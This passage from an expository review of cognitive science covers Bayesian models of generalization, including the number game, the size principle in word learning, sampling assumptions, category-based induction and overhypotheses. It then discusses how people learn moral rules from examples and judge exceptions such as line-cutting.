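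To judge a new number $y$, the player adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \text{ containing } y} P(h \mid X)$$

Suppose the player considers only these two hypotheses and "numbers from 11 to 21", and gives all three equal priors. The table shows the probability that the program accepts each new number.

| New number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
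|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| 17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 87 | 0 | 0 |

After one example, the player spreads belief over several hypotheses, and the answers look like judgments of similarity. After four examples, nearly all the belief is on one hypothesis, and the answers look as if they follow a rule.

The size principle alone can't explain why people choose "powers of two" after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so it makes those examples about twice as likely as "powers of two" does. The set containing just the four examples makes them even more likely, but a player who accepted it would never generalize to a new number. People ignore such hypotheses because they find them unnatural, which the model represents as a prior probability close to zero.

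Tenenbaum tried the game on eight people, who rated 30 test numbers on each trial. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings close to 0 or 1. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings fell gradually and dropped below one half about two or three units beyond the examples.

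The model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the ratings. It accounted for 74 percent without the size principle, and 47 percent when it used only the narrowest fitting hypothesis instead of averaging. Eight people is a small sample, though, and Tenenbaum chose the 5,083 hypotheses himself, basing them on how people group the digits from 0 to 9. As with kernels, much of the model's success depends on that choice.

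It is also unclear how people could do the calculation. Wu and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable once the set of hypotheses is rich enough to be realistic. Tenenbaum suggests that the brain might approximate it with two simpler processes, one counting shared features and the other picking the narrowest rule. That would explain why brain-imaging studies had seemed to find separate systems for similarity and rules.

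### Learning what a word covers

In 2007 Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle on word learning. They told 22 adults that a puppet spoke another language, then showed them photographs of objects. On each trial the adults saw one or three examples of a new word, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 objects. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested 36 children aged three and four, using real toys and asking about each object in turn.

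The table gives the percentage of objects of each kind to which people extended the word. It uses the animals as labels, but the figures average over all three domains. (The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.)

| Examples | Adults, other dogs | Adults, other animals | Children, other dogs | Children, other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three Dalmatians | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
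| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

The drop from 76 to 16 percent is the important result because the second and third Dalmatians are consistent with every meaning that the first one allowed. A learner who only crosses out disproved hypotheses would therefore have no reason to change her mind. Under the size principle she does have a reason, because if dogs are ten times as numerous as Dalmatians, three examples favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 1,000 to 1.

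Children who saw one toy heard its name three times, as often as children who saw three toys did. The difference between the groups therefore came from the number of objects, not from how often they heard the word. After seeing one example, the children also extended the word to other dogs much less than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults prefer middle-sized categories like "dog" because of their experience with how people use words.

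John Spencer and colleagues challenged the finding in 2011. When they showed the three examples one after another instead of together, people no longer narrowed the word's meaning and even widened it slightly. Spencer's team argued that seeing similar objects side by side draws attention to what they share, which would explain the original result without any reasoning about coincidences.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and found that the difference between the studies that mattered was the order of the trials. When people saw the single examples first, three examples narrowed the meaning strongly, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, even if the three appeared one after another. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared or reversed, probably because people who had just seen three Dalmatians didn't treat a single one that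 followed as their only example.

Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) had avoided the problem of order by using a between-subjects design. They also found narrowing, whether the three examples appeared together or in sequence, and even when all three were identical. So the effect is real in adults, but it depends on what people think the experimenter is showing them.

### How somebody chose the examples

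The likelihood $1/|h|^n$ assumes "strong sampling", meaning that the examples are drawn from the concept itself. Teachers often choose examples this way. Under "weak sampling", somebody picks a case without regard to the concept and then finds out whether it belongs. If a player picks 16 at random, the program is certain to accept it under both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The likelihood of acceptance is 1 for every hypothesis that contains 16, so their relative odds don't change when the program accepts it.

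The sandwich dispute in Indiana involved the same issue. The drafters' two examples, Subway and Jimmy John's, both sell sandwiches made with ordinary bread. That would be some evidence that the drafters meant to exclude tacos if they had drawn the examples at random from everything they meant to allow, but hardly any evidence if they just wrote down the first two chains they thought of.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether learners consider how examples were chosen when they infer a word's meaning. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects of the same narrow type. In the other, the teacher labelled one object and the learner guessed two more, usually choosing objects that looked like the first. Both groups ended up with the same three examples. But a learner who picks matching objects herself has less reason to think the word has a narrow meaning, and learners in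 that condition did extend the word more widely.

The original effect was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations, but it came from only 14 adults. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times. All five results were in the predicted direction, and two were statistically significant. Combining them with the original results for adults and children gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the first estimate for adults. People take account of where examples come from, but less than the original report suggested.

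Real examples often fall somewhere between strong and weak sampling. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee imagine someone learning how strong beer is from two glasses of Victoria Bitter, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale. All four contain about 4.5 percent alcohol. If they were four random beers, they would be good evidence that all beer is about that strong. But the second glass of Victoria Bitter adds almost nothing, and all three brands are Australian and tend to be served in the same places, so the learner shouldn't be very surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent.

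They represent this caution with a number $\theta$, the probability that any given example is a strong sample. With $N$ possible items in all, the likelihood of one example that fits is

$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{N} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|}.$$

In the number game, where $N$ is 100, the ratio in favour of "powers of two" after 16, 8, 2 and 64 is 4,800 to 1 if $\theta = 1$, about 1,200 to 1 if $\theta = 0.5$, about 30 to 1 if $\theta = 0.1$, and 1 to 1 if $\theta = 0$. So even a quite distrustful learner will narrow the concept after a few examples. Navarro and colleagues found that most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture differed greatly from person to person.

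### Do more examples narrow a category or widen it?

Exemplar models conflict with the size principle over how additional examples affect generalization. In exemplar models, each further example adds to a category's total similarity, so a category with more examples should attract more new items. Under the size principle, more examples within the same range should narrow the category. If every example falls in a range 10 units wide, the size principle favors a hypothesis that fits the range exactly over one twice as wide by 16 to 1 after four examples and by 4,096 to 1 after twelve.

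Both predictions had experimental support, but from different kinds of experiment. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, made the experiments as alike as possible. People saw either four or twelve rectangles from category A, each with a line inside, spread over the same range in both cases. In one experiment, people also saw four rectangles from category B and judged new ones that fell between the two categories. In the other, they saw only category A.

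With two categories, the eight extra examples made people about 7 percentage points more likely to choose A for a rectangle in between, but had no reliable effect when people rated probabilities instead of choosing. With one category, the extra examples made them 12 or 13 points less likely to say that the same rectangles belonged to A. Neither model predicts both results, even when adapted to the other task in the obvious way.

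Hendrickson and colleagues suspected that people had assumed different kinds of sampling. Someone who sees only members of A may suppose the experimenter chose them from A, which is strong sampling. Someone who sees members of both A and B may suppose the experimenter picked objects at random and then sorted them. In that case the size principle doesn't apply, and seeing twelve As and four Bs suggests that As are common.

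They tested this with another 298 people, who all saw two categories. Those told that the sixteen objects were a random selection widened category A, while those told that a helpful teacher had picked the eight extra ones showed no change. The cover story should make a difference if sampling is the explanation, but the teacher's choices should have narrowed the category. Hendrickson and colleagues admit that their account of the widening is partly after the fact, because the Bayesian theory doesn't predict when people will assume which kind of sampling.

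### From robins to geese

People also generalize from one known category to another. For example, they might be told that robins have some unfamiliar enzyme and asked whether geese have it too. Psychologists call this category-based induction, and they usually study it with unfamiliar properties, like the enzyme in the photograph study.

In 1990 Daniel Osherson and colleagues catalogued the patterns in such judgments. One pattern, typicality, is that people think a property is more likely to be true of all birds if robins have it than if penguins do, because robins are more typical birds. Another, diversity, is that a property seems more likely to be true of all mammals if hippopotamuses share it with hamsters than if they share it with rhinoceroses.

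Their similarity-coverage model explains both with two quantities. The first is how similar the known categories are to the one in question. The second, coverage, is how well the known categories represent the smallest familiar category that includes everything mentioned. To find it, one takes each member of that larger category, notes its similarity to the closest known case, and averages. The strength of the inference is a weighted average,

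$$\alpha \times \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{coverage}.$$

Suppose that the only birds are robins, sparrows, geese and penguins, with these similarities (invented for the example):

| | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Goose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Robins have an average coverage of 0.65 over the birds, compared with only 0.45 for penguins, which is the typicality effect. Adding sparrows to robins raises coverage only to 0.675, because sparrows are similar to birds that robins already cover. Adding penguins instead raises it to 0.85, which is the diversity effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the inference from robins to geese has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.58.

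The model also reproduces a mistake people make. They often rate the inference from robins to all birds as stronger than the one from robins to ostriches. This is a mistake because any property of all birds is also a property of ostriches, so the first conclusion cannot be more probable than the second. In the example, the inference from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.65, because only coverage counts when the conclusion is about a whole category, while the one from robins to penguins has a strength of about 0.43. A model that gave each conclusion its correct probability could not reproduce this mistake.

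Even so, Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, argue that Bayesian inference explains people's judgments better than similarity does. They tested their models on two classic sets of judgments and a larger one of their own. The Bayesian account also derives the diversity effect from a more general principle. If all mammals had the property, two randomly chosen examples would be unlikely to be as similar as hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses. That pair therefore suggests that the property belongs to a narrower group, such as large mammals, whereas including a hamster rules that group out. Osherson's coverage formula gives a similar answer but doesn't explain why coverage should matter.

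The size principle has weaker support in property induction than in word learning. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed it more often when strong sampling was made explicit, but not consistently. People also draw conclusions from someone's choice to mention a case. *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) showed that a negative example can make people more willing to generalize. For instance, hearing that robins have an enzyme and trout don't might make someone more confident that geese have it, because a helpful speaker who mentions trout seems to be distinguishing birds from other animals.

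### Trees, maps and food webs

In the similarity-coverage model, the inference from robins to geese has the same strength for every property, because the property doesn't appear in the formula. This is reasonable when the property is an unfamiliar enzyme. But if salmon carry a parasite, people may expect to find it in the bears that eat them more than in other fish, even though other fish are more similar to salmon.

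Charles Kemp and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people use different structures to reason about different properties. For inherited properties, the structure is a family tree of species. They assume that an underlying quantity varies smoothly over the tree, and that a species has the property if its value is high enough. The quantity follows a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on distance along the branches. A robin and a sparrow are close on the tree, so they probably share the property. A robin and a hamster are less likely to share it because they are connected only through a distant ancestor.

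Replacing the tree with a map changes the predictions. Kemp and Tenenbaum told people that a kind of Native American artifact had been found near certain American cities, then asked where else it would turn up. The distance between cities matters here, so a two-dimensional layout fits people's judgments better than a tree does.

Diseases need another change, because they pass from prey to predator. In the model for a food web, each species catches the disease by itself with some small probability and may also catch it from what it eats. Suppose tuna eat herring, the independent probability is 0.1, and an infected herring population infects the tuna with probability 0.6. If the herring have the disease, the probability that the tuna have it is

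$$1 - (1-0.1)(1-0.6) = 0.64.$$

In the other direction, tuna have the disease with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.154. If they do, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.064/0.154, or about 0.42, that herring have it too. The inference from prey to predator is stronger than the reverse, although the similarity between the two species is the same in both directions.

People reason in this way too. In experiments that Patrick Shafto, Kemp and colleagues published in 2008, the food-web model matched people's judgments about diseases better than the tree did, while the tree better matched their judgments about genes, even though the species were the same. Typicality can also become irrelevant. If poodles can bite through a wire, German shepherds surely can, and the inference is strong because poodles are a poor example of a dog that can do this. Kemp and Tenenbaum model such cases with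 a single scale of strength and an unknown threshold for biting through the wire.

One can object, as Goodman's complaint suggests, that these models succeed because the modeller picks the structure that suits each property. But the modeller bases that structure on facts that can be checked separately from the judgments the model has to explain, such as which species eat which and how far apart two cities are. It is harder to explain how people know which structure suits a new property, and Kemp and Tenenbaum mostly take that knowledge for granted.

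These structured models also use weak sampling, as Navarro and colleagues note, so effects like diversity come from the prior rather than the size principle. That may be an advantage, since people's judgments about properties follow the size principle only some of the time.

### Learning what kind of category to expect

Some of this knowledge may come from overhypotheses, which people can form about categories as well as functions. Goodman introduced the term with an example about bags of marbles. Suppose every bag that someone has opened held either all black or all white marbles. She draws one black marble from a new bag and expects the rest to be black. If the earlier bags had all held mixed colours, she would have learned very little from the same marble.

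In 2007 Kemp, Amy Perfors and Tenenbaum showed how a learner could acquire such a belief. Their model has a number $\alpha$ for how mixed the bags in general are, with small values meaning that each bag is nearly all one colour. (This is a different $\alpha$ from the one in Osherson's formula.) If black and white are equally common overall, the probability that the second marble from a new bag is black, after a first black one, is

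$$\frac{\alpha/2 + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

This is 0.95 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.55 when $\alpha = 10$.

The earlier bags are evidence about $\alpha$. Five marbles from one bag all have the same colour with probability 0.91 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and only 0.13 if $\alpha = 10$, so each such bag favours the smaller value by about 7 to 1. After four such bags, the odds are about 2,700 to 1. So the learner can become sure that bags are uniform after seeing only a few marbles from each, before she knows the next bag's colour.

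Young children seem to learn something similar about words. They tend to extend the name of a solid object to other things of the same shape, whatever their colour or material. Linda Smith and colleagues reported in 2002 that training could make this tendency appear earlier. Over several weeks they taught 17-month-olds names for four invented categories, each with two objects that had the same shape but differed in other ways. Afterwards the children extended entirely new names by shape, and outside the laboratory they learned names for objects faster than other children did.

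Kemp and colleagues gave their model similar training, and it learned the same preference. The model treats each category as a bag and each feature as a separate set of colours, so it learns that shape is uniform within categories while colour isn't. A second version also learns that there are different kinds of category, such as solid objects, which are named by shape, and substances, which are named by material. It does this by grouping categories, much as Model 2 groups points into separate relationships.

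The model shows that eight objects contain enough information to learn the preference, but not that children learn it this way. A network that gradually shifts its attention toward whichever features have been useful would also come to favour shape, which is how Smith and colleagues explain their results.

### Inventing a category

A learner with an overhypothesis knows something about categories she hasn't met, so she should be able to invent one. Thomas Ward studied this in 1994 by asking college students to imagine and draw animals from a planet very different from Earth. Most of the animals were symmetrical from left to right and had familiar sense organs and limbs, such as eyes and legs. When Ward told students that their animal had feathers, they were more likely to give it wings and a beak.

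The students had carried over both the usual parts of animals and the knowledge of which parts go together. Ward called this "structured imagination". This may be because people recall a particular animal, such as a bird, and change a few details. The instructions may also have contributed, because the students might not have considered a creature with no eyes, limbs or symmetry an animal.

Alan Jern and Kemp used less familiar material in 2013. They showed people several categories of crystals that differed in size and colour, then asked them to produce members of a new category. In some conditions the features were related within every category, so that larger crystals might have stronger colours, for example. People tended to give the crystals they invented the same relationship, even though the new category was their own.

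Jern and Kemp explain this as sampling in two steps. The learner uses the known categories to infer a distribution over categories, which describes where their centres lie, how much their members vary and how their features are related. To invent a category, she samples a centre and a pattern of variation from that distribution, then samples individual crystals from the new category. A person who only copied a known crystal and changed it at random would lose the relationship between size and colour, unless she also knew which changes go together.

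Sampling of this kind does not account for people's wish to make a new category different from the ones they know. Nolan Conaway and Joseph Austerweil reported in 2017 that when people invent a category, they place its members close to one another and away from the categories they know. A learner who only sampled from what categories are usually like would often produce a category that overlapped with an existing one.

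## Moral rules learned from examples

A moral rule covers a set of acts, much as a word covers a set of things, and children have to work out which acts from a few examples. A parent who tells a boy off for pulling the cat's tail rarely says whether he must also stop his sister from pulling it. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations suggesting that parents seldom teach young children moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they mostly say things like "don't!"

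The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children infer moral rules from examples using the same statistical reasoning they use to learn words, and that nothing about this reasoning is special to morality.

### Why an act-based rule is narrower

An act-based rule forbids only causing an outcome, while a consequence-based rule also forbids letting it happen. If a school's litter rule is act-based, a pupil breaks it only by dropping litter. If it is consequence-based, she also breaks it by walking past litter she could have picked up. Every violation of the act-based rule also violates the consequence-based one, just as every Dalmatian is a dog, so the size principle applies.

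Say there are 20 ways to break the consequence-based rule, and 10 of them involve dropping litter. If the examples are a random draw from the rule's violations, any particular case of dropping has a probability of 1/10 under the act-based rule and 1/20 under the consequence-based one. After $n$ such examples, the evidence favours the act-based rule by

$$\frac{(1/10)^n}{(1/20)^n} = 2^n.$$

The table shows the resulting probability that the rule is act-based, for a learner who starts with even odds and for one who starts at 10 to 1 against.

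| Examples of dropping | Evidence for act-based | Starting at even odds | Starting at 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

If a teacher scolds even one pupil for walking past litter, the act-based rule is out, however many examples had favoured it.

The figure of one half is only for illustration. A pupil probably walks past far more litter than she drops, and if dropping made up a tenth of the possible violations, each example would favour the act-based rule by 10 to 1. But the calculation also assumes that teachers would notice omissions as readily as acts. In practice, a child who drops a wrapper is easier to notice than one who fails to pick it up. If nine in ten scoldings under a consequence-based rule were for dropping, ten examples would favour the act-based rule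 by less than 3 to 1.

Adults seem to give children evidence from which they could learn moral rules. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, suggests that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking a playmate's cookie than for upsetting the playmate by not sharing his own. She thinks a few such cases, from different situations, could be enough for a child to infer a general distinction between acts and omissions.

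### One example, and the rules people already know

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that the size principle explains such distinctions. In their experiments, people saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and inferred what it covered. People concluded that the rule was act-based after seeing just one violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome.

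That is more than the size principle alone can explain if the act-based rule covers half the cases, because one example then gives odds of only 2 to 1. People probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any example. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis. Most of the rules people have learned are act-based, so they expect the next one to be too.

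Three studies tested whether experience can change the expectation. In the first, people learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade letting the outcome happen. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, people who had seen examples of strict liability laws, which hold people responsible even for accidents, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

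It is a little surprising that three rules were enough. If an adult had learned 100 rules, 90 of them act-based, and simply counted them, three more consequence-based rules would lower the act-based share only from 90 to 87 percent. People may have treated the rules in the experiment as a separate group, like the rules of a foreign country. If so, the studies show that people form overhypotheses about rules quickly, but are weaker evidence that the original expectation came from counting rules over a lifetime. An innate expectation could also change in response to evidence. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might have learned the expectation, which seems right.

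The premise that most rules are act-based is also open to doubt. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accept this, because his account predicts wider rules when the examples are wider. But he then has to explain why a child who hears many complaints about dirty dishes still expects the next rule to be act-based.

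Learners also draw conclusions about acts that no rule mentions. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that people who learn prohibitions tend to assume everything else is allowed, while people who learn permissions tend to assume everything else is forbidden. This makes sense if learners think the teacher chose what to mention, since someone who lists what is allowed probably means to forbid the rest.

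### Rules that bind only one group

Many rules apply only to some people. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a forest people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Psychologists often explain such rules by a tribal bias, an automatic tendency to assume that a group's habits are binding, but only on its members. In earlier experiments, children learned that creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and creatures called Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

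The size principle offers another explanation, because "Glerks may not wear ribbons" is narrower than "nobody may wear ribbons". Unlike the tribal account, it also predicts that people will infer the narrower rule more readily when Glerks are a small minority than when they are a large majority. If the rule covered everyone, four violations that all came from a small minority would be a striking coincidence.

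Partington and colleagues tested this on 480 adults. Most saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, where one group made up 20, 50 or 80 percent of the population. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. The adults judged whether other ribbon wearers were also breaking it, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They then repeated the task with hats.

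For a learner who starts with even odds, the four examples favour the narrow rule by $(1/0.2)^4 = 625$ to 1 if the group makes up 20 percent of the island, by 16 to 1 if it makes up half, and by 2.4 to 1 if it makes up 80 percent. The table shows the resulting probability that the rule covers the other group, alongside how often the adults applied the rule to that group and to the visitor.

| Share of island in the sampled group | Ideal learner, other group | Adults, other group | Adults, visitor |
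|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | less than 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The groups had names and looked different in every condition, and equal shares of both wore ribbons, so an automatic group bias can't explain why the answers changed with group size. People also applied the rule to the Zorg, a visitor who belonged to neither group, more often than to the islanders whom the video had passed over. They seem to have reasoned that the video could have shown those islanders breaking the rule but didn't, which is no evidence about someone who had only just arrived.

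But people responded to group size much less sharply than the ideal learner. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favour of rules that cover everyone, but no single prior fits these numbers. The 0.28 in the first row would require prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wider rule, and the 0.48 in the last row only about 2 to 1. The adults may have doubted that the examples were a random sample of violations. In the previous section's formula for such a learner, $\theta$ is the probability that an example is a strong sample. With even priors and $\theta = 0.07$, the formula predicts 0.27, 0.43 and 0.48, close to the adults' figures. Careless answers would also pull the figures toward one half.

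Other results in the study are better evidence for an inclusive prior. When everyone on the island belonged to one group, adults extended the rule to outsiders a little over 70 percent of the time. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the sampled group in 33 percent of usable trials when that group was a minority and in 18 percent when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 8 and 15 percent, respectively, and usually applied the rule to everybody. If people started with a tribal bias, the youngest children should have restricted the rule most often. They may have reacted differently in the berry experiments because those used general statements about what each group eats rather than individual violations.

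Experiments that Ayars and Nichols describe in *Rational learners and metaethics* indicate that people also use consensus to infer whether a claim is true for everyone or only relative to some group. According to May, Nichols compares this to an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then notices people in films calling it summer. She can conclude that both claims are true, each for its own hemisphere.

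### When a new rule meets an old concern

*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) describes two experiments in which people learned an arbitrary rule for choosing which hostages to save. Kidnappers held two groups, and the participant could save only one group. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Some participants learned to save the group with fewer spots, and others the group with more. During training, both groups always contained the same number of people, so neither choice saved more lives.

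In the first experiment, 130 people made 30 training choices and then 20 more without feedback. Those who had learned the fewer-spots rule followed it in 94 percent of training choices and 97 percent of later ones. This is modest transfer, since the later choices involved the same dilemma with new dice.

In the second experiment, with 240 people, each later choice was between a larger and a smaller group. When the larger group was on the die with fewer spots, people who had learned the fewer-spots rule saved the larger group 96 percent of the time, and people who had received no feedback saved it 89 percent of the time. People who had learned the more-spots rule, which required saving the smaller group, saved the larger group only 66 percent of the time.

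In the study, people usually abandoned a learned rule when it conflicted with saving more lives. In about a third of these choices, though, they followed a rule about spots and saved fewer lives. People who had followed the rule more consistently in training were also less likely to save the larger group. So newly learned rules sometimes override what people already cared about.

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) examines how children learn how much weight to give other people. Some societies regard hiring a brother as corruption, while others would think it monstrous to hire a stranger instead. In the paper's model, a person's utility includes the utilities of others, each multiplied by a weight. The weights come from general principles, such as kinship or group membership, so they also apply to people the learner has never met.

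As a simplified example, suppose a woman could give her brother a benefit of 3 or a stranger a benefit of 5, and she chooses her brother. If she weights her brother's benefit by $a$ and a stranger's by $b$, then $3a > 5b$, so $a/b$ is more than 1.67. Later she gives 9 to a stranger rather than 3 to her brother, so $a/b$ is less than 3. A child who saw both choices could predict that she would give 8 to a third stranger rather than 2 to her brother. The actual model allows for inconsistent choices and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the weights.

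A learner can infer someone's values without adopting them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners change their own values in two ways. In "external alignment", they move toward the values of people they care about. By itself, this would gradually average out the differences in a society and never produce a new moral idea. In "internal alignment", they adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, someone who grows fond of one outsider may give more weight to all outsiders. The researchers explored the model through simulations, which show that children could learn this way but not that they do.

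### Innate grammar and emotion

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that the evidence children get isn't enough to teach them the moral distinctions they make. His best-known examples are the trolley cases. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means to a good end than when it is a side effect. As Lopez explains Mikhail's argument, following the doctrine involves tracking ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and it is implausible that children learn these concepts through instruction. Mikhail therefore proposes an innate moral grammar, like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

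Nichols again replies with the size principle. May gives the example of a pupil who makes a classmate cry, either intentionally as a diversion or as a foreseen side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Outcomes that people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so if adults object only to the intended ones, a learner should infer the narrower rule.

This reply works only if the child already has the concepts of intention and side effect. The size principle helps a learner choose among hypotheses but doesn't supply them, which was also a limitation of the number game. A defender of the innate grammar can add that showing how children might learn a rule doesn't show that they do. Mikhail's examples also include a duty to rescue and a ban on unreasonable risks, which are harder to express as one set of cases inside another. It seems quite possible that the basic concepts are innate and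 that children learn which rules to build from them.

The other rival is the emotion account, which the psychologist Joshua Greene has defended. On this view, people reject pushing the man because harming someone at close quarters triggers a strong aversion, and no rule is needed to explain the judgment. The account readily explains why personal involvement affects people's judgments when the number of deaths stays the same. *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) tested it with versions of the two trolley cases that had as little emotional force as possible, and people still treated them differently. In another experiment, people distinguished between whether an act breaks a moral rule and how they judge it all things considered. Emotion could affect the overall judgment even if people have learned the rule by statistical reasoning.

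The three accounts make different predictions about how people interpret new rules. Suppose a farm has a rule about gates, and a new worker sees the farmer scold somebody for opening one. On the learning account, she will think the rule forbids opening gates but not leaving them open, unless the farm's other rules also cover what workers let happen. On the innate grammar account, she could make the same first guess, but the farm's other rules should hardly affect it. On the emotion account, an open gate isn't upsetting, so she has no particular reason to distinguish between opening it and leaving it open.

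The experiments with artificial rules favour the learning account, since people make the distinction and other rules affect it. But a nativist could say that the innate grammar has settings that experience adjusts, as some linguists say about language. And Greene's account is mainly about serious harm, which experiments on ribbons and hats don't test.

### A rational route to bad rules

People who infer rules correctly from examples will still learn bad rules if the examples are biased. Suppose a school forbids everyone to run in the corridors, but the teachers punish only pupils from a minority that makes up a fifth of the school. After four punishments, a learner who treats them as a random sample of violations will favour "the minority may not run" over "nobody may run" by 625 to 1. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has learned an unjust rule that the school never adopted. She could avoid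 this only by considering that the teachers might be biased.

Partington and colleagues accept the point and call it a "garbage in, garbage out" problem. They propose giving learners more evidence that fits inclusive rules, though they admit that this is difficult. Nichols, quoted by May, similarly replies that different evidence could move people toward more inclusive moralities. Such a change would be harder if people's moral rules came from a fixed grammar.

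Nichols also separates how people learn a rule from whether the rule is good. According to Paladino's (2023) Spanish-language review of the book, Nichols judges rules by their "ecological rationality", meaning how well they suit human psychology and last over time. A rule does better if it is simple and undemanding, fits people's emotions and doesn't strike them as unfair. People are also more likely to keep following it if they think others do. By these standards, Nichols finds act-based rules better than consequence-based ones.

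The separation is reasonable, but the standard doesn't remove the worry. A rule that bars a minority from voting is simple and places no burden on the majority, and it can last for centuries if the majority doesn't see it as unfair. Giving better examples is also an incomplete remedy, because somebody has to reject the old rule first.

May illustrates this objection with the change in Americans' attitudes toward gay people. Attitudes changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the cause was not mainly that young people learned different rules than their parents had. He thinks a larger cause was that people discovered that friends and relatives they loved were gay, and couldn't reconcile this with their moral views. This resembles internal alignment in the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, and it doesn't require authorities to change what they punish.

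## Moral judgment where the rule does not foresee the case

Someone can learn a rule correctly and still meet a case in which following it seems wrong. Adults who teach a child to wait her turn don't say whether a diabetic, someone who needs a napkin, or someone whose order was mixed up may skip the line. On the learning account, the child extends the rule to such cases based on the examples she has seen. A rival view holds that people set the stored rule aside and work out afresh what it is for, or what the people affected would accept. The psychologist Sydney Levine co-authored all the main experiments behind this view, most of which are about queues.

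### Three ways to judge someone who cuts in line

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) consider a customer who wants to skip a line of nine people in a coffee shop, each of whom takes a minute to serve. She might want to go straight to the counter because the staff gave her the wrong coffee, or because she is in a big hurry. People tend to accept the first reason but not the second, even if skipping the line would help her equally in both cases.

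Reasoning from the rule's purpose explains the difference. People first work out that the line is meant to give each customer one coffee for one wait, and then ask whether the exception serves that purpose. The customer with the wrong coffee has already waited for the right one, while the hurried customer would get a coffee without waiting.

People are rarely told the purpose of a rule. Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest that people infer it by asking why others would have agreed to the rule. In one of their examples, a traveller learns that villagers may take all the water they like from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one, unless they are pregnant or sick. She can guess that the distant well holds less water but that the water is better. The researchers predict that people make such inferences, but say this still needs testing.

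Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position felt free to do it. Suppose the customer only wants a napkin, which takes five seconds to hand over. If one customer in ten needs a napkin and they all go to the front, a nine-minute wait grows by about five seconds. But if half the customers are in a hurry and all go to the front, there is no longer a line. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* that without the words "felt free", the test would make it wrong to become a dentist, because things would go badly if everybody did.

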